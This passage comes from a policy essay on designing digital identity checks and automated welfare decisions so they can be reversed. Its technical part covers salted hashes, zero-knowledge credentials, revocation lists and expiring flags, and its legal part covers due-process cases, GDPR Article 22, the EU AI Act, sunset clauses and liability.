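4. The bar's reader checks the agency's signature, hashes the fact with its salt, and confirms that the result is on the list.

The other hashes look like random characters, but without salts, the bar could guess the values behind them. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second. With a 128-bit salt, the bar would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each date.

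Sharing only the facts a check requires makes function creep slower and easier to see. If bars never receive addresses, a government can't quietly use their records to find out who drinks outside their own district. It would have to make bars ask for addresses, and every customer would notice. American states already issue driving licences on phones that use this method, as does the European wallet, and it takes almost no extra computing. But it doesn't protect people from an office that demands every fact and refuses to serve anyone who withholds one.

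The licence also presents the same signature and hashes each time, so two bars that compare their records can tell that the same woman visited both. The agency can reduce this risk by issuing, say, 50 single-use copies of the licence with fresh salts and signatures. It then has more copies to issue and renew, and it could still recognise her if the bars passed the copies back.

### Unlinkable proofs

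A stronger method hides even the signature by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible.

A woman has a secret number, 6. Her public number is 18, the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 23. She wants to prove that she knows the secret number without revealing it.

1. She picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ divided by 23, which is 9.
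2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. She calculates 5 + 3 × 6 = 23, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 1. (Powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps here, so only the remainder matters.)
4. The checker compares 2¹, which is 2, with 9 × 18³. Divided by 23, that also leaves 2, so the proof succeeds.

The checker can't work back to 6 without knowing her random 5. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to at most one challenge, so they would succeed one time in 11. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. She picks a different random number each time, so the messages change.

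In this toy version, the public number 18 would still identify her. Credential schemes such as BBS, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, disguise that number too. The phone proves that it holds a valid signature from the agency on a set of facts that includes "over 18", and each proof looks unrelated to the last. Yivi, a Dutch identity app, already uses unlinkable proofs, but far fewer people use such proofs than use salted hashes. BBS relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, so a wallet that adopts BBS needs a way to switch to another scheme.

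Unlinkability makes some mistakes harder to repair. If a faulty update makes a service wrongly turn away 5,000 people, the service may have no record of who they were and so be unable to compensate them. This hardly matters at the door of a bar, but a benefit office has to know whom it refused, so it needs the decision log more than it needs anonymity.

### Cancelled credentials without a call to the issuer

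The bar also needs to know whether the licence is still valid. If it asked the agency each time, the agency would learn where and when the woman goes out, and could refuse her at one place and not another.

Instead, the agency can publish a list of ones and zeros, with one position for each licence. A zero means the licence is valid, and a one means the agency has cancelled it. Each licence contains its position in the list, such as 4,081,337. The bar downloads the whole list each night and looks up the position on its own machine, so the agency learns only that some bar downloaded the list. For 20 million licences, the list takes up 2.5 megabytes, about as much as a photograph. If the agency has cancelled only 1 per cent of the licences, compression can shrink the list to roughly 0.2 megabytes.

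The issuer can reverse a mistaken cancellation by changing the licence's entry in the list from one back to zero. The same licence works again the next day, without a new card or an office visit. This requires a list that allows suspension, because some systems treat every cancellation as final.

A thief can use a stolen licence until the bar next downloads its list, and a woman whose licence the agency has restored may have to wait just as long to use hers. Designers must also decide what happens if a download fails. A fail-open reader could accept the previous list for a week, which seems reasonable for proof of age but less so for a pilot's licence.

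A position number identifies a licence, so each single-use copy of the licence needs its own position. Unlinkable schemes can prove that a licence is not on the list without revealing its position, but they need more computing.

No list prevents a government from cancelling licences on a large scale. Kansas could have changed 1,700 entries from zero to one in a moment. But if the list is public, anyone who keeps the previous day's copy can count how many entries have changed, and a journalist might notice a sudden increase in changes before the letters arrive.

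The web has already moved in this direction. Browsers used to check with the issuer of a website's security certificate that the certificate was still valid, which revealed to the issuer what sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down this checking service in August 2025, partly for that reason, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

### A separate identifier for each sector

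China's joint punishment works because the court, the railway and the airlines all know a debtor by the same identity number. Austria gives each part of government a different one. A central authority holds a secret number for every resident, and the software calculates:

identifier for a sector = hash(secret number, sector's code)

The tax office and the health service see different strings of characters for the same person. Neither can work out the secret number or the other's string, so staff can't match their files by number alone. When the law allows an exchange, the central authority supplies the identifier in encrypted form, and only the receiving office can decrypt it.

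A government can then end one connection without affecting the others. If parliament decided that the tax office should no longer send data to the housing office, the authority would stop translating between the two offices' numbers, and nobody would need a new number. With a single universal number, each office would still have the number that identifies people in the other's files, even after the exchange had officially ended.

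This design makes sharing data harder, sometimes harmfully. A correction has to pass through the same translation as any other message, and services that depend on shared data, such as the Dutch benefits that start from a birth record, would need many approved links. The central authority also becomes a single point where a breach or a government order could reconnect everything.

Two offices that both store names and birth dates can also use them to match most of their files, even if the offices use different identifiers for the same person. In a country of nine million people, roughly 300 share any given date of birth, and usually only one of them has a given full name. Separate identifiers therefore need to be combined with limits on what else each office stores.

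These designs are much harder to add late. In 2018, India began giving some organisations a token in place of the Aadhaar number, but many databases already contained the number.

### Flags that expire

When software raises more flags than an agency's staff can review, unexamined suspicions accumulate. If it flags 10,000 people a year and staff can review 6,000, then 20,000 people have an unexamined flag after five years. Expiry dates limit this backlog. The software deletes each flag and lifts any restriction on the expiry date unless an official renews the flag and gives a reason. With a six-month limit, the same agency would never have more than about 2,000 unexamined flags.

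Some of the deleted flags will have been correct, so the agency will miss any fraud they would have revealed. It can reduce that loss by reviewing the most serious flags first. The design fails if officials can renew thousands of flags with one click, if another office keeps a copy with no expiry date, or if the same model flags the same person again the next morning. Britain's housing benefit model could repeat flags in a similar way, since it took no account of recent reviews. The software therefore needs to store the facts behind an expired flag and not flag the person again until those facts change.

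Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to four working days. After that they must make the payment or refuse it, so they can't hold it indefinitely. China's credit repair rules also make records expire, but a limit of up to three years would be far too long for someone waiting for rent money.

An expiring flag restores a person's access if nobody renews it, but an expiring credential ends her access if nobody renews it. A wallet that needs a fresh credential every day removes the need for a list of cancelled credentials, but if the issuer's computers fail, or an official sets them to skip one person, she is locked out by the next morning.

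### Practising the fallback route

A fallback such as a staffed counter or a paper form protects people only if it still works when they need it. An office could test this by switching off its automated check for one day each quarter and serving everyone through the fallback, while an observer records how many people got what they came for and how long it took.

Such a drill might show that an office which normally handles 400 claims a day can manage 120 by hand. A three-day failure would then leave 840 claims waiting. If the restored software can process 500 claims a day, 400 of those will be new claims, so the backlog will take more than eight days to clear. Knowing this, the office could plan to pay people with no other money first and complete the remaining checks later.

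Hospitals regularly practise working on paper in case their record systems fail. Some software companies go further and randomly switch off parts of their own live services, a method Netflix popularised with a program called Chaos Monkey. Cash already provides a fallback for payments, and offline digital money could provide another.

Drills take staff time and make some people wait longer on the day. They can also give false comfort, because an office that knows the date can bring in its best staff, and a paper form is no fallback if a clerk has to type it into the same broken system. Offices can also test the manual route by sending a small random share of ordinary claims through it all year. This keeps staff in practice and shows whether the manual and automated routes reach the same decisions, which a single day's drill would not.

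The results would also show ministers what it would take to run the service without the system, a figure they rarely have when they consider withdrawing it. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without a fingerprint, so it could have seen this figure in its ordinary accounts.

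## Legal rules that keep decisions and systems reversible

An agency can drop any of these designs in its next software update unless a law makes it keep them. The law can also do things that software cannot, such as making an agency pay for its mistakes or ending a system that nobody votes to renew.

### A hearing before benefits stop

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought a recipient no longer qualified for welfare would recommend ending the payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not speak to him. If he agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing later and would get the withheld payments if she won, but officials admitted they missed the deadlines for these hearings.

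The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that a state could not stop someone's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and the court treated welfare as a kind of property because the law entitled qualified people to it. The court warned that stopping payments during a dispute could deprive someone of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

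The city therefore had to hold a hearing first. It had to tell the recipient its reasons and let her speak, question any witnesses against her, and bring a lawyer if she could find one. The person deciding had to be impartial and explain the result. But the hearing could be informal, and the city did not have to keep a full record as a court would.

The city had argued that stopping payments before a hearing would avoid many hearings, because most people accept a decision to end their benefits. The court accepted that holding hearings first would cost more and that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. But it said the state could limit the loss by holding hearings quickly. Justice Hugo Black disagreed because he saw nothing in the Constitution that required a government to keep paying money it did not owe. He also predicted that agencies would investigate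 applicants for longer before paying them anything. This objection is serious because a right that begins with the first payment gives an agency a reason to delay that payment.

Entrenchment happens partly because claimants suffer most of the harm from an agency's mistakes. A hearing before a decision takes effect counters this because, if payments continue until the hearing, delay also costs the agency money.

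### The three-factor balance

Six years later, the Supreme Court limited this right in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c*, 1976). George Eldridge received disability insurance payments. In 1972 he told the state agency that his condition had not improved, but the agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and decided he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments ended, but have a hearing only afterwards.

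The court said that judges should weigh three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost on this test. People do not have to be poor to get disability insurance, so the court assumed that wrongly stopping it would usually do less harm than wrongly stopping welfare. It also thought that medical reports were fairly reliable and that hearings on demand would cost too much. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that his family was sleeping in one bed.

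The test resembles the calculation for continued payment in the previous section. Judges can apply it to software, but they need to know how often the software is wrong. If an agency never measures its errors, a claimant will find it harder to prove that a safeguard would be worth the cost.

### The Idaho Medicaid case

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what people can achieve by using these rights against a formula. When the case began, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho were living at home or in the community with help paid for by Medicaid. Each year an assessor filled in a six-page form about each person's needs, and software turned the answers into a budget. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted the total further for her other answers.

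In July 2011 the state sent notices that cut people's budgets without explaining why. Some of the people affected sued in January 2012. The judge, Lynn Winmill, ordered the state to restore the old budgets and rejected two versions of the notice because neither gave proper reasons.

The lawsuit also gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state had begun with 3,512 people's records, but so many had errors or gaps that it built the tool from only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. State staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, but nobody had checked the figure. A manager said the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit, so the case also delayed repairs to the tool.

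Staff used to reconsider the software's figures, which raised 62 per cent of the budgets, but the department abolished that step. After that, people could only appeal, and they had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that no rule defined. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not raise a budget. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet the officers refused to let people use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Most of these people could not appeal without help, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

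Winmill applied the three-factor balance to these obstacles. He decided the risk of error outweighed the publisher's possible losses, especially because a court order could stop people circulating the booklet. The state also had to define "health and safety", give reasons when it refused more money, and find a committed helper for each person before confirming a cut. He held that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process, and told the state to repair and test it. The case also overcame the limit Gilman sees in individual hearings, because 16 people sued on behalf of everyone in the programme.

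The two sides settled later that year. Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* promises each person the highest budget they have had since July 2011 until a new model is ready, and says that Medicaid will pay trained helpers to assist with appeals. Replacing the tool has gone much less well:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The court approved the settlement, which aimed for a new tool within two years |
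| June 2022 | The state missed a deadline that the court had set |
| August 2023 | A judge ruled that the state could not keep the new tool's manual from the people it assessed |
| March 2025 | The court held the state in contempt |
| January 2026 | The state described its work on a replacement as back to "square one" |

The plan to use the new tool ended because its publisher refused to share the disputed manual and stopped working with Idaho. Each side blames the other for part of the delay. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) attributes the missed deadline to new concerns that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised in spring 2022. In *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs, accuses the state of trying to keep secrets.

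Winmill took a position between them in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). He found that the state had worked hard and could not have foreseen the problem with the manual, since a group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped evaluate the tool. But he also found that the state had postponed the change to avoid running the old and new tools side by side, and that it should have asked the court for more time first. He ordered the state to pay the lawyers' fees for monitoring the settlement for one year. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

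A person who keeps her full budget can still lose the provider she spends it on if legislators cut payments to providers. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators cut payments to the organisations that provide this care by $21.8 million. Some argued that earlier increases had been meant for new services and a budget tool that never arrived.

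The Idaho case reversed decisions very effectively, restoring the old budgets within months or years, and they have stayed in place, but it has not yet reversed the system. Courts can forbid an agency to use a bad tool, but they cannot easily build a good one, and the agency still depends on suppliers. Idaho might have avoided years of delay if the original contract had required disclosure of the manual.

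### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, so ending a benefit would qualify. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

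For public services, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most, because it lets a government legalise its own system. Another weakness is that the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid it by employing someone to approve every automated recommendation, although European regulators say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

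The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling she would have had no remedy, since SCHUFA would deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

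The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials nearly always follow, even if an official signs the letter. It would probably not apply where staff decide without seeing the score, as they do with Britain's model for benefit advances. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

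Article 22 helps to counter the loss of experienced staff, because an agency that must offer human intervention has to keep some people who know how to decide a case. But the protection is weakening. A 2025 British act lets organisations make most decisions by computer alone, as long as people can ask for a human afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions that are necessary for a contract, even if a human could make them.

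### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The ban applies when an AI system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, is out of proportion to the behaviour, or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

Refusing a child a school place because of her father's debt would meet the first test, but the ban might still not apply to a Chinese-style blacklist, because a court can list people who have disobeyed its judgments without using AI. The ban is more relevant to welfare agencies that predict fraud. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an agency that bases its predictions on details with no clear connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality.

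Most AI used in welfare remains legal, but its suppliers and users face stricter duties. The Act classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier must test the system, check its data for bias, document how it works and ensure it keeps logs. A public body must assess the system's likely effect on people's rights before first using it, register it in an EU database and assign trained staff to oversee it. A person harmed by a decision can ask what part the AI played.

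These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes to the law that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Requiring an assessment before first use is good timing, because a system is easiest to abandon before anything depends on it. The long transition weakens this benefit, since an agency that installs a system in 2026 could spend four years building services around it before having to comply.

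The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. This would probably exclude some of the worst cases, including Robodebt and Australia's penalty system for job seekers, which both applied fixed rules. The duty on public bodies to keep logs is weak too. They can delete logs after six months unless another law provides otherwise, which is far too soon for a dispute over an old debt.

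### Whether human oversight works

Many of these laws assume that a human will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he reviewed, some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

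Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Studies show that people often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He also argued that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame to the officials who fail to catch the mistakes. He would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

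Officials don't always defer to software. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored software's advice on which employment programme would suit each job seeker. It also cites a hospital system that raised alerts on 18 per cent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff who receive so many alerts can stop paying attention to them. This doesn't undermine Green's argument, because an official who ignores all advice isn't catching errors either.

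A stronger reply is that human review works better before a decision than after it. An official who looks at every flag before payments stop also sees the cases of people who would never appeal. She doesn't have to contradict a colleague, and her own mistakes are easier to correct. Idaho's experience partly supports this, because staff who reconsidered the software's figures increased most of them, but a controlled comparison of early and late review would be stronger evidence.

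Human review before a decision takes effect isn't enough if the reviewer can't change the result. In Australia's unlawful cancellations, officials were involved beforehand but had no way to decide that a payment should continue. A law that requires human review should specify what the reviewer may decide and what evidence she must see, and require the agency to publish how often reviewers disagree with the software's result.

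### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It counters the political advantage of the status quo, because supporters of a system have to win a vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to remove it. In practice, supporters often win the renewal vote.

| Measure | First limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's emergency anti-terrorism powers of 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or replaced them until 2000, then passed a permanent law |
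| 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020 |
| State agencies in Texas, since 1977 | Usually 12 years | Legislators have kept roughly four in five |
| The EU's Covid certificate | June 2022 | The EU renewed it once and let it expire in June 2023 |

These are well-known examples, so a general renewal rate can't be inferred from them. The Covid certificate is the closest to a conditional access system, since some countries required people to show it to travel or enter a restaurant. It ended after its purpose had largely disappeared, but the World Health Organization adopted the technology for its own network of health certificates.

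A sunset date works best if it comes before other services depend on the system. In the earlier hypothetical example of entrenchment, a two-year clause would have forced a vote while withdrawal was still worthwhile, but a five-year clause would have come too late. Legislators would also need to know the system's error rates and the cost of running the service without it. Otherwise, they would have to rely mostly on the agency's claims.

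The clause has to end the check and leave the benefit in place. If the authority to pay benefits expired along with the software, legislators would have to renew both to avoid cutting off recipients' income.

### Limits on how agencies use data

Purpose limits are meant to prevent function creep. Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. But a government can pass a law that permits a new use, if the law is necessary and proportionate to an important public aim. The legislation behind SyRI listed the system's purposes but still allowed officials to combine almost any kind of data.

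A promise is even weaker when no law backs it. Singapore's government said that data from its Covid contact-tracing app would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then limited this to serious crimes. Germany's law on motorway tolls for lorries is stricter. It forbids anyone to use or seize the toll data under any other law, even to investigate a murder. Such a ban can hinder serious investigations, which explains why few governments make such promises.

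In its response to the British government's consultation on a digital identity scheme, which has since been cancelled, Big Brother Watch noted that the police would have had a legal basis to search the identity photos with facial recognition. The group wanted the law to rule this out from the start. A later parliament could still repeal an explicit exclusion, but ministers would have to make the case for repeal in public.

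### Rights to paper and cash

A legal right to a non-digital route stops an agency from closing its in-person counters once most people have moved online. Big Brother Watch argued that without such a right, nothing would stop Britain's voluntary digital identity from becoming compulsory. It also wanted a rule that nobody could lose a service they were entitled to because the government had revoked their digital identity.

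A few places have passed laws to protect offline access to services. The Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to an offline life to its constitution in 2023, after 94 per cent of voters approved it. A 2024 law in the Brussels region requires public bodies to keep a counter, a phone line and a postal service, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. The EU's rule that its identity wallet must be voluntary has a similar aim but does not guarantee a counter.

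The exception in Brussels could become a problem, because an office can call its counter disproportionate once most visitors have gone online. A right to a phone line also helps little if nobody answers. Big Brother Watch cites figures from the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, showing that the helpline for digital immigration status received 483,000 calls in a year. Many callers could not get through. The law would protect people better if it set a maximum wait and made the agency publish its results.

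Some laws protect cash in a similar way. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of two Germans who wanted to pay their broadcasting fee in cash. It ruled that people must in principle be able to settle a debt with euro banknotes, but that a country may restrict this in the public interest if people have other lawful ways to pay. Norway strengthened its rules in October 2024, so that most staffed shops must take cash from consumers. Since January 2026 Australia has required larger grocery and fuel retailers to accept cash for purchases of up to A$500 between 7 am and 9 pm.

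Handling cash costs shops money and exposes them to theft, which is why the Australian rule exempts small businesses. Limiting the duty to essentials seems a fair compromise, since someone whose card has stopped working needs food more urgently than a television. The duty only helps people who can get cash, so it also depends on banks keeping cash machines and branches open.

### Making the state pay for its errors

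Liability makes an agency pay for losses that would otherwise fall on claimants. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress if an organisation has broken the regulation. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom MiDAS had accused could sue the state for damages under its constitution, which led to the $20 million settlement. Idaho had to pay $400,234 for the first four years of work by the plaintiffs' lawyers. But the European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss.

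Lawsuits are slow, and most people with small losses never bring one. A fixed payment would be simpler. Airlines in the EU already owe passengers a set sum for many long delays, and passengers don't have to prove any loss. A benefit agency could likewise add a set sum to the back payments it owes whenever it wrongly stops someone's benefits.

The earlier example of cheap checks shows how this would change an agency's choices. In the group with only 0.3 per cent of claims overpaid, the agency gained 35 cents per claim by checking without reviewing the flags. If every wrong flag stopped a payment, the check would lose money if the agency owed each wrongly flagged claimant more than about €18. In the group with 4 per cent overpaid, it would be cheaper to have a caseworker review every flag if the agency owed each such claimant more than about €173, assuming the caseworker caught every mistake.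 If only a quarter of the people affected received the money, the sums would have to be four times as high to have the same effect, so the agency should pay automatically.

Taxpayers would fund these payments, and a finance ministry might take them out of the benefits budget. Managers might also deny mistakes to avoid paying. Parliament could reduce both problems by charging the payments to the agency's administrative budget and letting an outside body decide which stops were wrongful.

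### Cost, delay and fraud

Fraud is the strongest reason to limit these rights, because a gang using stolen identities could collect money for weeks if an agency had to hold a hearing before stopping payments on any suspect claim. *Goldberg* leaves room to deal with this, because it protects people who already receive a benefit and sometimes allows officials to act first, citing cases in which they seized spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins. An agency could therefore hold a first payment briefly while it checks the applicant's identity. Gangs are also unlikely to send anyone to a prompt hearing, so offering one is a fairly good way to separate them from honest claimants.

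Delay is harder to address, because each safeguard adds a step. Black's fear that agencies would pay new applicants more slowly applies here too, so a right to a hearing also needs a deadline for first payments. Deadlines alone are not reliable, as New York and Idaho both missed theirs. A deadline is more effective if missing it benefits the claimant, for example by releasing the payment.

The cost of a right depends on how many people use it. Hearings for everyone would be very expensive, but most people whom an agency rightly cuts off don't ask for one. If many people do ask and most of them win, the agency's check is wrong too often, and fixing it would also reduce the number of hearings.
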